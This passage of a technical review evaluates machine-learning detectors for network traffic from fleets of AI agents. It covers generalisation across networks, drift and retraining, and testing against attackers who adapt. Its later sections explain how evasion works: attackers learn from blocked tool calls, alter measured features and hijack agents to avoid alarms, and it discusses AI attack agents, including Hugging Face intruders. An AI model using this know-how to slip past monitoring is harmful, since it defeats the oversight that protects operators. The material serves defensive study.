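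That feature may itself be an artifact of how the data was captured or converted. About half of the home records were attacks, so attacks without a port made up about 20% of all the records. Yet only 11.5% of the records used ICMP, the one common protocol in the data that has no ports. The others had probably lost their port numbers during capture or conversion. Removing ports completely doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on another network either. Hakim and colleagues cite a study in which detectors that used neither ports nor IP addresses still lost up to 30 percentage points of macro-F1 between industrial datasets.

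They also report that the choice of test set can reverse which network looks harder. All four models did better on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 than on Gotham when tested on "balanced" samples, and worse when tested on the natural mix of traffic. Their published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the "balanced" samples contained about 37% attacks for WUSTL-IIoT-2021 and only 10% for Gotham. At those shares, always answering "attack" gives an F1 of 0.54 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 and 0.19 on Gotham, and this difference probably explains most of the reversal. F1 scores are comparable across networks only if the share of attacks is the same. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on that share.

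All these datasets except part of Gotham's design come from purpose-built test networks, and real traffic might transfer better. Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Task to Rule Them All*, using traffic from two large networks in different countries, each with thousands of real users. The classifiers had to identify which of 25 services, such as Outlook or Instagram, a connection was for, using the sizes, times and directions of its first 30 packets with content. This task differs from detecting attacks, but it uses the same kind of evidence as the session classifiers for agents.

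XGBoost was right 93% of the time on the network it was trained on and about 23% on the other one. The best method, a transformer, reached 35% on the other network. Both teams recorded their traffic in October 2021, so changes over time cannot explain the drop. Akbari and colleagues also matched the labels and inputs, so the likely causes are differences in users, devices and network equipment.

They also found that a classifier's design can depend on the dataset its inventors used. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the best detectors on ANT, was 98% accurate on the data its inventors built it for. Retrained on ordinary encrypted traffic from one of the two large networks, it was 71% accurate. It needs about 200 packets to do well, and three quarters of the connections on that network had fewer than 50. An operator whose agents run short sessions might see a similar drop, even after retraining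 the detector on local data.

In all four studies, a high score on the home network was a poor guide to performance on a second network. The ranking of classifiers at home was not a much better guide. Atif and Ali's two classifiers tied at home but scored far apart elsewhere, and Hossain and colleagues' best classifier at home, the random forest, fell well below the do-nothing baseline. In Akbari and colleagues' study, classifiers that did better at home usually did better elsewhere too, but XGBoost fell from first place to third. The evidence is limited because two of the four studies use the same dataset, UNSW-NB15, and none includes agents.

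### Traffic that changes over time

A detector can also fail on the network where it was trained, because the traffic changes. Researchers can measure this with a time-ordered split, training the detector on earlier traffic and testing it on later traffic. Atif and Ali describe a 2024 comparison in which BERT, a language model, had a weighted accuracy of 98% on a random split. On a split by date, which put new attacks in the test set, its accuracy fell to 79%.

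The effect of time on a detector's accuracy depends on what changes during that time. Akbari and colleagues tested their classifiers on traffic recorded on another network in June and again in October. The transformer, which was trained on data from October, was 30% accurate on the June traffic and 28% accurate on the October traffic. The four-month gap had almost no effect compared with the change of network.

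Agent traffic probably changes faster than that, and in sudden steps. For example, a detector trained before the July 2026 MCP release would have received sessions without the usual opening handshake as soon as the operator updated its software. Operators can also replace the model behind a whole fleet in an afternoon.

A defender can watch for such changes without labelling anything, by comparing the detector's scores from two periods. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, do this with histograms. Suppose a detector scored 1,000 sessions last month and 1,000 this month:

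| Score | Last month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 20% |

The difference between the two columns is their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p_i$ is this month's share in row $i$ and $q_i$ is last month's, then

$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.092$

To check whether chance could explain this, the defender pools all 2,000 sessions, splits them at random into two groups of 1,000 and recalculates $D$, repeating this many times. Random splits here give about 0.002 on average, so a value of 0.092 shows a real change. If sessions from the same agent resemble one another, the defender should shuffle whole agents instead of single sessions, or the test will give too many false positives.

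The test cannot distinguish an update from an attack. It can also miss a new kind of attack, because an attack that the detector scores as harmless does not change the histogram.

### What retraining costs

When traffic changes, someone usually has to label new examples to retrain the detector. Hakim and colleagues measured how many their classifiers needed to recover on Gotham. The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 labelled samples, when its F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One neural network reached 0.585 with 2,961 samples but fell to 0.429 with 14,805. Another barely improved, and the last never did. The comparison is uneven because the tree was retrained on its original data plus the new samples, while the neural networks used only the new ones.

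Labelling 14,805 samples at ten minutes each, the time assumed earlier for a first look at an alert, would take one analyst about 2,470 hours, or more than a year of work. Labelling in bulk would be faster where the defender knows which machines were involved. Finding enough attacks would be harder. Roughly one in ten of the Gotham samples was an attack, but on a fleet where one session in 10,000 is compromised, 14,805 random sessions would contain only one or two compromised sessions. The defender would have to stage attacks to get enough examples.

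Mousavipour and colleagues try to avoid manual labels. Their system uses the existing detector to label the new traffic, selects a small set of old and new samples that accounts for the change in traffic, and retrains on those. An extra training term keeps the updated model from losing what it learned earlier. They trained it on 2007 traffic from Kyoto University, adapted it with 2011 data and tested it on data from 2011 to 2014. Across their datasets, its F1 was up to 11.72% higher than one earlier method's and up to 7.42% higher than another's.

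Their second experiment, which trained on a 2017 dataset and tested on one from 2019, is less convincing. The 2019 data had few harmless samples, so they generated more, and about 98% of the harmless samples in the balanced set were synthetic. They also gave the classifier IP addresses, connection identifiers and timestamps, which can reveal which machine ran the attacks and when. A more general risk of self-labelling is that if the old detector mistakes a new attack for normal traffic, retraining teaches the updated one to do the same.

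An easier first step is to keep the detector and reset its threshold using recent harmless sessions from the new network. This needs no labelled attacks, although somebody should check the highest-scoring sessions for real compromises. It would bring a false positive rate of 27% back down, but would also lower recall. Atif and Ali report results at only one threshold, so they don't show how much recall XGBoost would have kept. A defender can measure the loss in recall by staging a fixed set of attacks on the new network and counting how many the detector still catches.

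### Testing across agent datasets

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a detector on one dataset of agent traffic and tested it on another. The closest results come from varying conditions within a single dataset. For example, Pouryousef and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply when the agent teams in the test data were organised differently from those in the training data.

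The easiest cross-dataset test would use tool-call content. Zavrak already has RAS-Eval and ATBench in the same format but scored them separately or pooled them. Training on one and testing on the other would need no new data. The two datasets define "unsafe" differently, which would lower the score somewhat, so the results should separate attacks from agents' own mistakes.

Testing is harder with encrypted traffic, because ANT seems to be the only available dataset with malicious agent sessions. Zhang and colleagues labelled agents and their activities, and Pouryousef and colleagues labelled models, prompts and tasks. Researchers could run an ANT-trained detector on the harmless agent runs in the Pouryousef dataset and count false alarms. That would be a severe test, since those runs contain model calls from inside one machine and no web traffic, but it would not measure recall.

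### A hold-out protocol for agent traffic

Until more datasets exist, an evaluator can hold out parts of a single dataset. Zavrak did this with tasks, and it can also be done with the other factors in the table. Holding out each factor exposes a different shortcut. ANT allows only some of these tests.

| What to hold out | Shortcut it exposes | What ANT allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Recognising the job instead of the attack | 20 tasks, three of them misuse |
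| Agent software | One program's background traffic and habits of reusing connections | Three programs, but two of them ran only one model each |
| Models | A model's speed and the size of its replies | Three models, all with Claude Code |
| Networks | Distances, operating systems and capture settings | Two servers, one in China and one abroad, both in Alibaba's cloud |
| Later months | Old software versions and old attacks | Nothing, since each program has a single version |

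Codex CLI and Qwen Code are the only programs that ran a single model each. Holding either out also removes its model, so a drop in performance could come from the software or the model. Running every program with at least two models would fix this in a future dataset.

The full protocol has six steps:

1. Define a compromise in writing and apply the same definition to every source of data.
2. Look for features that identify the source. Test each feature alone, as Atif and Ali did, and train a classifier to tell harmless sessions from two sites apart. If it succeeds easily, the features that it relies on are suspects. Expect to repeat this. Akbari and colleagues cite a team that had to collect its data again three times before it was satisfied that no shortcuts were left.
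3. Hold out one factor at a time, and fix the features, settings and threshold using only the training side. Rotate the factor so that each task, program, model and network takes a turn as the test set.
4. Hold out everything at once, so that the test contains unfamiliar tasks, software, models and networks from a later month.
5. Reset the threshold on a sample of harmless sessions from the new network and repeat the test, to see how much of the drop this recovers.
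6. Report recall and the false positive rate for each held-out group, along with the worst group and the score for always raising an alarm. An average can hide one network where the detector catches nothing.

Rotation also allows testing on more of the scarce attack sessions. ANT's random split tests on 20 malicious sessions, but the whole dataset has 416. If each misuse task serves as the test set once, all 416 contribute to the estimate. With a recall of 0.85 and independent sessions, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 3 percentage points, compared with about 16 for the original 20 sessions. The real margin would be wider, because sessions of the same task resemble one another.

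In step 4, holding out one of three misuse tasks, one of five agent set-ups and one of two servers would leave only about one session in 30 for testing, or 14 of ANT's 416 if the sessions were spread evenly. It is therefore better to record new sessions. At ANT's average cost of about 70 cents a session, 200 malicious ones would cost around $140, although misuse sessions may cost more than average. Setting up a second network with different equipment would probably cost more than the recordings.

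To test on later months, an operator could train on January to March, set the threshold in April and test May, June, July and August separately, with the same staged attacks each month and a few new ones. If recall on the repeated attacks were 85% in May and June but 65% in July, the operator would need to retrain about every three months, or sooner if the drop followed a software update. Each software update should also start a new test period, since a fleet can change more in one release than in three months without one.

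## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

Testing on held-out tasks, software and networks shows how a detector performs under changes that weren't designed to defeat it. An attacker who adapts changes traffic on purpose to avoid an alarm, which researchers call evasion. Several studies from 2026 measured evasion against network classifiers. Most altered numbers in a table instead of sending altered traffic, and few let the attacker respond to the detector.

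### What the attacker knows and controls

A claim that a detector resists evasion means little unless it describes the attacker. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker in terms of five powers and assesses how realistic each is for someone who already controls a machine on the network.

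| Power | What the attacker might have | How realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Access to read or add to the data behind the detector | Rare, because the data sits on protected machines or with a vendor |
| Features | Knowledge of the measurements the detector uses | Partial knowledge is likely, because an expert can guess many of them |
| Model | Knowledge of the detector's type and settings | Unlikely |
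| Feedback | A way to learn which traffic raised an alarm | Difficult, because alarms go to the security team |
| Depth of change | Control over real traffic, or over the measurements computed from it | Real traffic only, unless the attacker controls the detector |

In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023, updated 2026), elShehaby and Matrawy argue that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and cannot reach the training data. Most published experiments, they argue, assume an attacker with much more knowledge and access. They point out that an intruder who could freely read a detector's verdicts would already have so much control that evasion would hardly be necessary.

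An attacker who hijacks an agent in a fleet may be able to learn from the detector's responses and alter its measurements. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three ways to get feedback: seeing which traffic an automatic system blocks, reading the detector's logs, and buying the same commercial product to practise on. They consider the second unlikely and the third feasible only for skilled and highly motivated attackers. A gateway that blocks tool calls provides the first kind of feedback, since whoever hijacked the agent can see which calls went through. If the detector relies on logs written by the hijacked agent's own software, the attacker can also alter its measurements directly. Extra knowledge can help a great deal, and simulated attackers on model servers often escaped the alarm when they knew the sampling seed.

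### Altered tables and real traffic

Changing the measurements is much easier than changing the traffic they describe. The purchasing agent's short model call had four packets, with gaps of 0.01, 0.79 and 0.03 seconds, so its flow record shows a duration of 0.83 seconds and a median gap of 0.03. A researcher editing the table could cut the duration to 0.05 seconds and leave the median alone. No real connection could produce that record, because a median of 0.03 means at least two of the three gaps are 0.03 seconds or longer, so the duration must be at least 0.06.

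Tests that alter tables of traffic data can overstate the risk by including changes that would break the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy note that receiving machines discard packets with faulty headers, and that studies rarely check whether an altered attack still works.

The same tests can understate the risk, because a real attacker can do things the table doesn't cover, such as using a different attack or working from another machine. Apruzzese and colleagues count only small changes to a known attack as evasion, which makes classifiers easier to compare but leaves out attackers who switch to completely new malware.

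### Moving attacks towards average traffic

Atif and Ali ran a test of this kind on the XGBoost and RoBERTa classifiers they had trained on the Australian dataset. They took 15,000 attack flows and moved each one step by step towards the average harmless flow:

$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,\mu$

Here $x$ is a measurement of the attack flow, $\mu$ is the average of that measurement over the harmless training flows, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the change. If an attack flow has 1,000 packets and the harmless average is 100, a strength of 0.2 gives 820 packets. The researchers kept counts as whole numbers and left six of the 29 features, such as the protocol, unchanged. The test set also contained 15,000 unaltered harmless flows. The recall figures below follow from the published F1 scores and false positive rates.

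| Strength | XGBoost F1 | XGBoost recall | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 99.9% | 0.994 | 99.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.970 | 95% | 0.980 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 0.692 | 53% | 0.955 | 92% |
| 0.20 | 0.619 | 45% | 0.968 | 94% |
| 0.40 | 0.820 | 70% | 0.888 | 81% |
| 0.50 | 0.772 | 63% | 0.945 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 0.655 | 49% | 0.925 | 87% |

XGBoost's recall fell by almost half between strengths of 0.10 and 0.15, then partly recovered. Atif and Ali suggest this happens because its decision trees split each measurement at fixed cut-offs, so a small change that crosses one can flip the result. Testing at a single strength could mislead, because the classifiers look nearly equal at 0.10 but their F1 scores differ by 35 percentage points at 0.20. Each classifier's worst result, 45% recall for XGBoost and 81% for RoBERTa, is a better summary because an attacker would look for it.

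The comparison has to include harmless flows because without them precision would always be 1, and a classifier that flagged everything would look perfectly robust. RoBERTa had come close to flagging everything on the Canadian network. In this test it flagged only 0.81% of harmless flows, and XGBoost flagged 0.57%, so RoBERTa's high recall did not come from indiscriminate alarms.

However, the simulated attacker never reacts to the detector. The direction of every change is fixed in advance and would be the same for any classifier. At a strength of 1.0, all the attack flows land on a single point, the average of the harmless flows, so XGBoost's F1 of 0 and RoBERTa's of 0.996 each reflect one decision repeated 15,000 times. Atif and Ali rightly base no claim on these scores. Even at lower strengths, the 15,000 flows contain only about 8,350 distinct ones.

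RoBERTa classified a single flow with the average measurements of harmless traffic as an attack, which raises a doubt about its success. One possible reason is that an average of tiny DNS lookups and large downloads resembles neither. If so, the test shifted attacks towards measurements that are rare in real traffic, which may have made them easy for RoBERTa to flag. Atif and Ali expect an attacker who imitated a real harmless flow to be harder to catch.

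The paper's scores are not a bound on robustness in either direction. The paper calls them an upper bound because a real attacker might not be able to make some of the changes. But an attacker with fewer choices would evade the detector less often, which would make the scores a lower bound. A cleverer attacker would evade it more often.

RoBERTa was also much slower, processing on the order of 100 flows a second, about 5,800 times fewer than XGBoost. At 89 flows a session, the example fleet's 200,000 daily sessions would produce about 206 flows a second, so the operator would need several copies of the model.

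Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, also found tree-based classifiers fragile. On traffic from internet-connected devices, a random forest's accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, from 99.98% to about 27%, under the smallest change they tested, one hundredth of a standard deviation per feature. A neural network kept 95.5% accuracy. The forest's remaining accuracy is close to the share of harmless traffic in the dataset, so it may have been labelling nearly everything harmless.

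However, the features included each flow's identifier and timestamp. If the forest had learned when the researchers ran each attack, it would fail as soon as a test shifted the timestamps slightly. Shortcuts of this kind also make detectors fail on other networks, and an attacker on a real network would not need to evade this one.

### Eight attacks on fifteen classifiers

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested more attacks and more classifiers on a mixture of several public datasets of flow records. Alatawi used eight published algorithms to alter attack flows until they fooled one neural network, then gave the altered flows to that network and 14 other classifiers. This imitates an attacker who cannot reach the real detector and practises on a substitute. The test still favours the attacker, because the substitute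 had the same training data and features as the other classifiers. This study also altered tables of flow records.

Average recall fell from 0.87 on ordinary attacks to 0.67 on a test set that also contained the altered ones. This second figure hides much of the damage, because more than half the attacks in that set were unaltered. With 230,879 unaltered and 205,224 altered attacks, the recall on the altered ones alone must have been

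$\frac{0.67 \times 436{,}103 - 0.87 \times 230{,}879}{205{,}224} \approx 0.44$

About 56% of the altered attacks therefore went undetected. The paper reports an average success rate of 0.41 in its summary and 0.56 in its results, and this calculation supports the higher figure. The same method gives estimates for single classifiers that are accurate to within a point or two. The false positive rates can be calculated from the published balanced accuracy.

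| Classifier | Unaltered attacks caught | Altered attacks caught | Harmless flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 98% | 75% | 6% |
| Multilayer perceptron (neural network) | 91% | 68% | 1% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 48% | 1% |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% | 1% |
| The network used for practice | 92% | 18% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 | 87% | 44% | 9% |

LightGBM has the highest score in Alatawi's ranking, but it also flagged several times as many harmless flows as XGBoost, so some of its resistance to altered attacks may come from a looser threshold. The multilayer perceptron is arguably the better choice, since it caught nearly as many altered attacks with far fewer false alarms. Alatawi would have to compare the classifiers at the same false positive rate to settle the question.

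Alatawi then tried three defences. Combining several classifiers by voting or similar methods barely helped, and between 52% and 60% of altered attacks still escaped detection. Retraining the classifiers on altered attacks (adversarial training) cut the average escape rate to 25%. Combining the two, with LightGBM as the base, cut it to 3%. Seven of the eight attack algorithms then failed completely, and one succeeded 27% of the time.

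The 3% figure applies only to the kinds of attack in the defence's training data, which contained more than 820,000 flows altered by the same eight algorithms and built against the same practice network. Nobody altered new flows to fool the defended classifier. The algorithms also leave recognisable traces, since a separate classifier could identify, with 97% accuracy, which algorithm had altered a flow. The defence may have learned those traces, which an attacker using another method would not leave. A fairer test would train the defence on seven algorithms, test it on the eighth, and then attack the defended classifier itself.

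### Detecting the alteration

Another approach adds a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes two of these. The main detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild harmless traffic, so a poor reconstruction suggests an attack. PANDA, a published evasion attack, fools such detectors by changing the gaps between packets. One of the new detectors checks whether the reconstruction errors are concentrated in those gaps, and the other is a small autoencoder that reads only the gaps.

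| Detector | Altered windows flagged | Unaltered windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of errors | 38,947 of 39,058 | 2 of 39,058 |
| Gaps only | 1,323 of 1,342 | 1 of 1,342 |

Each window holds 235 packets. Despite the near-perfect totals, the first detector caught only 28% and 24% of the altered windows for two kinds of scanning involving a smart light bulb. It missed only 111 windows in all, so these two cases together can hardly have contained more than about 150 windows, too few to affect the total much. The equal numbers of altered and unaltered windows suggest that many of the unaltered ones were the original attacks, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic is less certain than it appears in the table.

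A more serious problem is that saving the altered traffic as packets undid most of the alteration. Packet files store times in whole microseconds, and the clock has to move forwards, so the times were rounded. The original autoencoder's scores then returned almost to what they had been before the attack. The first detector was tested only on altered traffic in the computer's memory, which had never been turned into packets. The second was tested on saved packets, but those had lost most of their ability to evade detection. Neither result shows how well the detectors would catch traffic that is both real and evasive.

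PANDA's apparent success in memory overstated the risk, although Bunzel and Siwakoti expect that later attacks could survive the rounding. They assumed the attacker did not know about the new detectors and left adaptive attackers to future work.

### Letting the attacker respond

In an adaptive test, attackers and the detector's developers take turns responding to each other. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes an example outside network security, in which a classifier used hardware measurements to spot AI training disguised as other computing work. In each of five rounds, the researchers designed disguises aimed at the classifier's current weaknesses and then retrained it on them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on a family it had not trained on. They also added measurements that someone hiding training could not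 suppress without stopping the training.

Retraining helps, but an attacker can respond to it. elShehaby and Matrawy found that regular retraining made attacks less effective even when the new data contained no altered examples, probably because an attack tuned to an old model works less well on the new one. In *NetGuise* (2026), a classifier learned in each round from the altered traffic of previous rounds, and the strongest attack's lead over the others grew from about 21 to 30 percentage points.

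A similar test for agent traffic could work as follows:

1. Give the testers a goal that can be checked, such as moving a marked file out of an isolated test network or making an agent call a forbidden tool.
2. Write down which of the five powers they have, including how much they learn about alarms.
3. Count an attempt as a successful evasion only if real traffic achieved the goal and raised no alarm.
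4. Retrain the detector after each round, then reset its threshold to the same number of false alarms a day. Otherwise a rise in recall might only mean more alarms.
5. Keep one family of attacks out of all the training, and report its recall separately.
6. Report the number of attempts the testers needed, and the time and extra traffic that each success cost them.

None of the evasion tests on network classifiers described above used agent traffic, so the first round alone would produce new evidence.

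### Features that are costly to change

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) found that the further an attacker had to move an attack's measurements to evade detection, the more delay and extra traffic the attack needed. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) ranks features by how easily an attacker can change them in real traffic, so that a defender can choose the resistant ones. Packet timing is easy to change, while the destination address is very hard to change. The table applies this idea to agents and model servers.

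| Feature | Why changing it is costly | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Commands and stolen data must pass through a place the attacker can reach | Public services that the organisation already uses |
| Total volume sent | Data has a minimum size, and sending it slowly takes time | Keys and short documents |
| The action itself, such as a tool call or login | The attack needs it | Permitted tools with ordinary arguments |
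| Replies from other systems | The other system determines their size and timing | Connections where the attacker controls both ends, or a hijacked model server |
| Timing and packet sizes | Changing them is usually cheap | |

A volume limit can greatly slow the theft of large files. The purchasing agent uploads about 180 kilobytes in a session, so at 100 sessions a day it sends about 18 MB. If the defender notices anything more than 10% above that, the attacker can send an extra 1.8 MB a day undetected. At that rate, the 16 MB archive from the Hugging Face intrusion would take nine days to send, and the 731 MB file more than a year. But an attacker who controlled all 2,000 agents in the example fleet could send the larger file in about five hours, so the defender also needs a limit on the fleet's total to each destination. Neither limit would stop the theft of a single contract, which is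 only a few kilobytes long.

This ranking suggests a weakness in the session classifiers tested on ANT. They had no IP addresses and relied on sizes, times and directions, which are mostly easy for an attacker to change. It would help to add whether any member of the fleet has contacted the destination before, since this is harder for the attacker to change and does not depend on particular addresses.

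### What is unknown about attack agents

An attacker may also use an AI agent to do the adapting. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting agents that carry out cyberattacks, call the question of what such agents' behaviour looks like "an open research problem". They say that there is little data on it from networks or individual machines. They list six questions that current detection methods are poorly equipped to answer:

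- Does the activity come from an agent or a person?
- Is the agent staying within its permissions?
- Is its behaviour malicious?
- Which methods and models is it using?
- Is this an isolated incident or part of a campaign?
- Who is responsible?

One forecast is that agents will be harder to detect than human attackers, because an agent can vary its behaviour so much that no pattern repeats often enough for a defender to learn it. The example cited is malware that asked a language model to rewrite its code every hour. Recorded attacks support this forecast only partly. Rewriting code defeats file signatures, but the malware still has to contact the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face adapted constantly but left a long trail of failed actions.

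Repeated attempts can help the defender, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues also argue. If a detector has a 5% chance of catching each attempt and an intruder needs 50 attempts, the chance of escaping notice is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Raising the detection rate to 10% per attempt cuts this to about 0.5%. The calculation assumes attempts are independent. An agent that learned which attempts had raised alarms could avoid repeating them, so a defender has good reason to limit the feedback an attacker receives.

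The report proposes three ways to learn more about attack agents: running them in controlled tests, collecting data from honeypots and incident reports, and working backwards from what they need. For example, an attack agent must chain tools together and may need to call a model. The report's example of a telltale pattern is malware that contacts a language model while it runs, which would be very unusual for most software. In an organisation with its own agents, this sign would be useful mainly on machines that are not supposed to run agents.
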